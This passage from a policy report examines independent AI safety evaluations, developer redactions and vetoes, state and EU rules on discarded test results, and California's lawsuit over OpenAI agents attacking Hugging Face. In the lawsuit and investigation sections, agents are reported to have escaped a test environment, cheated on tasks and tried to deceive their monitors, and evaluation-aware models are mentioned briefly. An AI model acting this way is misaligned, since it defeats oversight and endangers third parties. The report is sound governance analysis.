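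Anthropic had a general veto over publication of METR's review because the two organisations were still testing the arrangement. But Anthropic allowed METR to say publicly throughout the process that a review was under way. This made the veto less dangerous, because outsiders would have noticed if no review had appeared. The veto didn't stop METR from publishing its judgement that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate.

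The veto may have affected the report even without redactions, because a reviewer who knows about a veto may soften a draft before sending it. METR wants future agreements to limit the developer to redactions.

#### Restraint without a veto

METR has been unusually open about this kind of restraint. It sent participating companies a draft of its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* a week before publication to notify them, not to seek their approval, and made only minor edits in response to their comments. Formally, METR had more freedom here than in its review of Anthropic's risk report.

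But METR acknowledged that its need for good relationships with companies influenced the process. It offered them a "silent exit option", which presumably let them withdraw without public notice. It also set a fairly high bar for challenging redactions and sometimes chose not to make unflattering claims. Some interesting supporting details were also removed without a specific note to readers. Better contract terms can't remove this pressure, because the evaluator still wants the company to invite it back.

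#### The Hugging Face investigation

METR and Redwood planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating how its agents had attacked Hugging Face, but they spent six days there over three visits. According to Reuters, the researchers noticed gaps in the data, and OpenAI supplied a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit. Had they kept to the original plan, they would have worked from a less complete record.

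The gaps may have had an innocent explanation, since the attack involved hundreds of agents and a huge number of messages. Charnock and colleagues add that the investigators couldn't query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. The investigators also had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. An investigation can therefore be incomplete even with willing cooperation.

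OpenAI redacted non-public information from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The investigators state that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing else important to their conclusions. They told Reuters that they had edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback. They stood by their findings and praised the access OpenAI eventually gave them.

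Feedback can make a report clearer and correct unfair wording. But changes of emphasis can affect what most readers remember, even if every finding stays in. Readers can't compare the drafts, so they have to trust the investigators' judgement about what mattered. METR and Redwood said their decisions about drafting, editing and redaction were also influenced by the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents.

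#### The pilot with undisclosed redactions

METR and Redwood's separate pilot ran from 21 July to 11 August. Each organisation sent one researcher, and OpenAI accompanied them on site. The researchers could see internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff. The computers OpenAI lent them never left the premises.

The evaluators agreed to publish only a broad summary and not to disclose redactions independently, so readers can't tell whether OpenAI removed an important finding. This is weaker protection than METR had in the review where Anthropic held a veto, because METR could have reported any redactions there. The pilot's detailed internal report may still have helped OpenAI improve its safeguards. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in later assessments.

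### The October negotiations

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators who could publish their main findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to give evaluators employee-like access, and the company later said they should have "editorial independence", but the details of these arrangements proved harder to agree on.

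In October, Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over what embedded evaluators could publish. Two people familiar with the talks said the companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. By 8 October, according to one person, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on.

Anthropic told Reuters that the report didn't accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to approve reports from new firms while the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said it would redact confidential information, and evaluators could say whether it had made major redactions.

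These replies fit much of what Reuters reported. Anthropic acknowledged wanting approval rights in some cases, and the companies' positions may have changed during the week. Reuters had also seen a contract that could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent, although it didn't name the developer.

Anthropic's distinction between old and new evaluators makes some sense, because a new firm may not know which details are sensitive. But a new firm has the most to gain from pleasing its client, so it may be the least willing to resist changes to its report. A time limit on the approval right, or a list of allowed reasons for refusal, would reduce this problem.

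More than 200 researchers signed a public letter that set out minimum conditions for embedded evaluation. They called for broad access, independent control of findings and protection from retaliation.

### Apollo's agreement with OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. Apollo Research would study whether models could secretly work against their developers, and Transluce would examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests. METR would look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its answers. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, would help OpenAI's researchers monitor training. OpenAI promised the assessors "deep access", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, and linked the agreements to its commitments under the White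 House accord.

Apollo planned to send six people for four months and to publish two reports. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes its publication terms on his blog, thezvi. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. It can also list the questions it could not answer.

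These terms are much better than the summer pilot's, because readers will know if a redaction has weakened the evidence. The rule about unfavourable findings will be harder to enforce. A transcript of an unreleased model behaving badly is both unfavourable and confidential, so OpenAI could have both an acceptable and an unacceptable reason to ask for its removal.

The terms on using staff statements matter most for detecting a discarded result. Apollo can't publish information from discussions with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an employee tells Apollo that a team left a bad run out of its report. If Apollo finds the run in the records, it can publish that the run was left out. Otherwise it needs OpenAI's confirmation. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limits the conclusions, so readers would learn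 that something was missing but probably not what.

UA.News reports in *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* that Apollo may discuss confidential matters only with employees whom OpenAI has authorised, although Apollo can suggest candidates. Infobae reports that the parties must also record their formal conversations. A record protects both sides against misquotation, but it may discourage an employee from criticising a manager's decision.

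OpenAI can also withhold information if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property. It agreed not to withhold data merely because the data might be unfavourable.

### The dispute over scope

In early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, wrote on social media that OpenAI was interpreting the assessment's scope as only one part of one model's training. Outside experts told TechCrunch that Apollo couldn't credibly judge OpenAI's systems on that basis, according to Infobae.

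OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access the company planned to give. He said evaluators had access to OpenAI's largest training run so far, its transcripts and monitors, and staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. He was disappointed that Meinke had tried to influence decisions while talks continued.

Both descriptions may be accurate, because even OpenAI's largest training run is still one run. Whether one run is enough depends on the claim Apollo has to test. The run could provide good evidence on whether training rewarded a model for undermining its developer. But Apollo also has to assess whether models have tried to do this while employees were using them for other work, and for that it would also need records of internal use.

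Neither side publicly identified a request that OpenAI had refused, and OpenAI didn't say which part of Meinke's statement was wrong. Outsiders therefore can't settle the dispute. A written list of requests, with the date and reason for each refusal, would make such disagreements much easier to judge.

Nightingale, an AI safety nonprofit, argued in a memo that Apollo Research's access was insufficient and that Apollo would probably have to report that it couldn't reach a conclusion. Apollo did this before with Claude Opus 4.6, because the model was aware of being tested, and recorded it in *Scheming research*, a public list of its assessments. This time the cause would be OpenAI's decisions about access. That would embarrass OpenAI, which gives the company a reason to offer more access.

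Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed also said that the agreements would make it easy for OpenAI to hide things. Mowshowitz reports that they had been closely involved in METR's Hugging Face investigation, and that OpenAI had ostensibly dismissed them for sharing information inappropriately in an outside collaboration. One of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that in his last week he had watched external auditors negotiate over small improvements in access that Altman had already promised in full. The three know the company from the inside but are in conflict with it, so their account needs support from other sources.

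Transluce said that its access to OpenAI wasn't comparable to an employee's, and OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment was narrower than METR had proposed. Mowshowitz welcomes the work but points out that none of the four organisations will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Transluce may come closest, because it and OpenAI intend to carry out a second assessment in early 2027, in which Transluce would receive information about how evaluation results affect release decisions.

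### Confidentiality and independence

Developers have good reasons to keep some information secret. A report could reveal how a company trains its models, or describe a security weakness before anyone has fixed it. Reuters reports that companies also worry that embedded evaluators could take secrets to competitors. To prevent this, the companies have discussed having employees observe the evaluators and barring evaluators from working at two laboratories at once.

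Both measures have drawbacks. Staff may speak less freely in front of a colleague who is there to watch, and an evaluator with only one client depends more on keeping that client. Physical controls avoid some of these problems. If documents and computers can't leave the building, an evaluator can take away only what it remembers or writes in its report, and the company can check the report for specific secrets without approving its conclusions.

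One of Reuters' sources said that the information a company considers valuable may also be necessary for judging a model's risk. This is a serious problem for assessing a new training method, but much less of one for auditing changed results, because most of the important facts in such an audit aren't trade secrets. An auditor could state that a developer ran a test eight times, reported one run and excluded 14 transcripts, and that the model would have crossed the threshold on the pooled results. This would reveal almost nothing about how the model works or what the questions were.

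A developer that refused to let an auditor publish such counts would usually need a better reason than confidentiality. Confidentiality might be enough if a test's existence is sensitive, such as when the test is based on an undisclosed software flaw. The auditor could then give the details to the board or a regulator and tell the public that it had done so.

Evaluators would still depend on developers for future access. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know they give something up for their privileged access. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors and says that payment never depends on their findings. That rules out a direct reward for a good result, but an assessor could still lose later work after a bad one. Brundage and colleagues therefore want other ways to pay auditors, and a separate body that can withdraw an auditor's accreditation.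 Such a body could punish compliant auditors, which would also protect honest ones by making it harder for developers to hire someone more lenient.

### Results that public bodies withhold

Evaluators can take some concerns to a government, but public bodies withhold results too. In August 2025, WIRED reported that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology had finished a study of a red-teaming exercise and never published it. Over two days in October 2024, researchers in the exercise attacked AI systems and found 139 new ways to make them misbehave. Anonymous sources told WIRED that the institute had held the study back because it feared a clash with the incoming Trump administration.

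The institute had no model to sell, so the commercial pressures on a developer can't explain why it didn't publish the report. If the sources were right, the reason was political. Whatever the reason, companies didn't get findings that could have helped them test their own systems, and outsiders didn't know the report existed until someone told a journalist about it.

A public body can make it harder to discard evaluation results by announcing each study when it begins and giving a date by which it will publish the results or explain the delay. Private evaluators could do the same if developers agreed to it before the work started.

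## Legal duties when evaluations or safety rules change

A developer can turn down an auditor or negotiate a contract, but it has to obey the law. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws for developers of the most powerful AI models. The European Union regulates these developers through its AI Act, and following the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is one way to comply.

None of the three state laws specifies how often a developer may rerun a safety test or when it may disregard a result. The laws affect these choices indirectly, through rules about what developers publish and whether they follow their own frameworks.

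| Instrument | In force | Enforced by | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | The state attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | The state attorney general, alongside a new office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois's SB 315 | 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 | The state attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
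| The EU's AI Act | 2 August 2025 for general-purpose models, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 | The European Commission, through its AI Office | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The main duties in the state laws apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. For a company just above that threshold, a $1 million penalty is about 0.2% of annual revenue.

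The state laws also cover only catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. A developer that discarded a bad result from a test for flattery or social bias would therefore face little legal risk under these laws, though consumer protection law might still apply.

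### What California requires

Under SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large developer must publish a safety framework, review it every year and comply with it. The developer chooses its own thresholds but must describe in the framework how it sets them, applies safeguards and decides when to update its rules.

If the developer makes a material change to its framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law sets no standard for the justification and doesn't limit the change to future models. A developer could raise a threshold on 1 March because a finished model has just crossed the old one, release the model on 5 March, and wait until 31 March to publish the change and its reasons.

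The developer has to publish its results sooner, by the day of release. It must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk under the framework, their results and how far outside evaluators took part, and it can do this in a system card. In the example, readers could see the score on 5 March but might not learn for another 26 days that the threshold had moved.

This duty applies only to models the developer makes available to others, so OpenAI did not have to publish such a report for GPT-6.1 Astra, which it never released. For models in internal use, large developers send summaries of any catastrophic risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, usually every three months. These summaries are exempt from public records requests, so the public may not learn of an unfavourable result about an unreleased model even when the state does.

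SB 53 also prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, and prohibits large developers from making such statements about whether they follow their frameworks. A developer has a defence only if the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances, so an executive's sincere belief in an unreasonable claim is not enough.

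The law is weaker on record-keeping. A developer that redacts a published document, for example to protect trade secrets, must describe and justify the redaction and keep the full text for five years. But it has no general duty to keep transcripts of every test run, including runs it never wrote up.

Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, but a bad test result doesn't by itself count as one. The definition includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it. The exclusion is sensible because a developer that had to report every such deception would have a reason to stop testing for it.

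### What New York and Illinois add

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) lists the law's effective date as 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The amendments brought the law closer to California's and, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their earlier level. A first violation can now cost a developer up to $1 million, where the limit had been $10 million, and each later one up to $3 million, where it had been $30 million.

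The amending bill, published by the New York State Senate (2026), repeats California's rules on framework changes, reports at release and misleading statements almost word for word, but it requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject. The new office in the Department of Financial Services can also make rules, which may let New York require more than the statute does.

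The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* goes further by requiring an auditor to check every year whether a large developer has complied with the rules on frameworks, reports and misleading statements. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, but the duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor begin a year later.

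The developer has to give the auditor all the materials reasonably necessary for this work, although it can require the auditor to read them on its premises and restrict note-taking. The auditor's report must describe:

- whether the developer has substantially complied
- any material deviations and the reasons for them
- the strength of its internal controls, including the authority of the senior staff in charge
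- the audit's methods and the kinds of information the auditor reviewed

The description of the information the auditor used will help readers most when a developer has discarded a result. If it shows that the auditor worked only from final reports, readers will know that the auditor had little chance of finding a missing run. The Act doesn't specifically require the auditor to examine a log of evaluation runs, so whether an auditor sees one will depend largely on what the auditor asks for and what the developer accepts as necessary.

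The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. The Act lets the developer redact material for reasons such as trade secrets and security, but gives it no right to veto the findings. The developer and the auditor can't have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The developer still chooses the auditor and can hire a different one the next year.

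An annual audit may come months after a release, so it is more likely to deter a developer from hiding a result, or to reveal a hidden result later, than to stop a particular model from going on sale.

### Staff who know about a dropped result

California and Illinois prohibit developers from retaliating against staff for reporting certain concerns, if those staff assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Staff can report to the attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company with the power to act, and in Illinois also to the state's emergency management agency. These provisions don't cover disclosures to journalists or outside evaluators.

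The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or poses a specific and substantial danger to the public. An evaluator who saw a colleague delete a bad run might lack reasonable cause to believe either, if the framework was vague and the danger uncertain. Other laws in both states protect employees more generally.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that New York's law has no whistleblower provisions. California's SB 53 already requires an anonymous internal reporting channel, with monthly updates to the employee and quarterly reports to directors, although the article presents these requirements in Illinois's law as an advance on California's protections.

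According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, California's law also lets employees sue over retaliation and recover their legal fees, whereas the New York and Illinois laws bar private suits. In California, once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

### The European code

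The AI Act is binding, but developers can choose whether to use the Code of Practice to show that they comply. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the whole code, xAI signed only its safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

The safety chapter calls for more documentation than the state laws. Before releasing a model that poses systemic risk, a signatory prepares a Model Report for the AI Office. In it, the signatory explains why it considers the risk acceptable and includes the results of its evaluations, with random samples of test inputs and outputs. The signatory also keeps a detailed description of its evaluations and their results for at least ten years after the release.

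When a signatory changes its framework, it adds a changelog entry with the date, the version number and an explanation of how and why the framework changed. The AI Office gets access to the new version within five business days of its approval. That is faster than the 30 days the US states allow, although the public may see only a summary. The code doesn't prohibit a change that benefits a model already under test, but the changelog dates would help the AI Office spot one.

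Signatories must have independent outside evaluators test the model, in addition to their own staff. Outside testing isn't required if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they can't find a qualified evaluator after a proper search. The Model Report includes any available reports from outside evaluators, which makes it harder for a developer to commission a test and then ignore it.

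### A discarded cybersecurity test

Suppose a developer's framework calls for stronger safeguards if a model solves at least 50% of a set of cybersecurity tasks. A new model solves 56%. Staff decide that the tasks are flawed and write a different set, on which the model scores 41%. The developer releases the model without the safeguards, and its system card gives only the second score.

| Instrument | Discarding the 56% and releasing without the safeguards | Publishing only the 41% |
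|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Prohibited if the framework ties the safeguards to that test; otherwise left open | Probably has to disclose the first result if the test was part of an assessment under the framework; prohibited if the card is materially misleading |
| RAISE Act, from 2027 | Same as California | Same as California |
| SB 315, from 2028 | Same as California, with an auditor to check | Same as California, with an auditor to check |
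| EU code | Left open if the developer can justify the replacement and its judgement of the risk | Must document the first test and report relevant results to the AI Office; the public summary may omit them |

The answers for the US states depend heavily on the wording of the developer's framework. If the framework names the original set of tasks, the model has crossed the threshold, and the developer has broken its own rule by omitting the safeguards. If it refers only to "appropriate cybersecurity evaluations", the developer can argue that the new tasks were more appropriate. The attorney general would have even less to enforce under a framework that rests on an overall judgement, like xAI's of June 2026.

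The statutes also leave unclear whether the duty to publish results covers the first test. The attorney general could say that the test was part of the assessment, so the developer had to include its result. The developer could reply that the law requires only summaries, and that a faulty test was never a valid assessment. The attorney general's argument seems stronger, because the developer ran the test to apply its framework and rejected it only after seeing the score.

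The system card's exact wording also matters. "The model did not reach our cybersecurity threshold in testing" would be false if the original test defined the threshold. "The model solved 41% of our cybersecurity tasks" is literally true, but it could mislead readers who assume the developer ran only one set of tasks. If the developer published both scores and explained the fault, it would have a good defence against a charge of misleading the public, even if it had broken a specific promise to add safeguards.

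A rerun of the same test raises the same questions, because reporting only the best run could be materially misleading.

These laws also give developers a reason to promise less. A precise threshold creates a duty that the state can enforce. A developer can avoid that duty and still comply by writing a framework with vague thresholds that leaves most decisions to its own judgement.

### Anthropic's two documents

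In December 2025, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet SB 53's requirements and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document. Critics object that the compliance framework requires less of the company than the voluntary policy does. If only the compliance framework counts as Anthropic's framework under SB 53, the company can break or drop a promise that appears only in the Responsible Scaling Policy and still comply with its legal framework.

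Anthropic says its voluntary policy describes what it believes best practice should be, even where this goes beyond the law or differs from it. There is a reasonable case for keeping the policy separate from legal requirements, because if every ambitious promise could lead to a penalty, companies might stop making them, and the public would learn less about what they consider safe.

But the separation also weakens the rule on framework changes. SB 53 had been in force for almost two months when Anthropic gave up its commitment to pause in February 2026. The company published its reasons, although on its reading the law would require a justification only for changes to the compliance document.

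The attorney general might not accept that reading. SB 53 defines a framework broadly, as documented protocols "to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and the Responsible Scaling Policy could fit this description. Even if it doesn't, the ban on misleading statements covers any claim about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. Anthropic could therefore face legal trouble for falsely claiming to have followed the voluntary policy, but not necessarily for openly departing from it.

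### The White House accord

At the federal level, companies have made only voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

The accord isn't legally enforceable, so it carries no penalty for a company that withholds records from its auditor. From 2028, however, Illinois can penalise a large developer that fails to hire an auditor.

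### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its agents' July attack on Hugging Face. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* describes claims of public nuisance and violations of the state's Unfair Competition Law. No court has ruled on the allegations.

Several of them concern how OpenAI ran its tests and what it told the public about them. According to Bonta's office, OpenAI gave assurances that it ran experimental tests under strict controls and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. His office called the test environment "flawed and exploitable" (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026) and said OpenAI knew the models were dangerous when it tested them there.

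The Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes the complaint's broader claim that OpenAI's safety and security promises are deceptive. Bonta contrasts those promises with models that, he says, the company "developed, trained and evaluated" even though they cheated on tasks and tried to deceive their monitors.

These allegations concern unsafe testing and misleading assurances, not changed or discarded scores. But a court's view of the assurances could matter for altered results too, because a developer that hides a bad run may also mislead the public about its testing. Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the conduct he describes. For a large developer, that could cost far more than SB 53's $1 million penalty.

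OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He pointed to OpenAI's published technical and independent reports, its stronger safeguards and its new framework for identifying when agents depart from their instructions.

The two sides also disagree about OpenAI's cooperation with the state. The complaint, as quoted by CyberScoop and repeated by The Vanguard USA, says OpenAI answered subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. Pusateri said the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and would continue to. If the complaint is right, even a state with subpoena power can struggle to get a developer's internal records.
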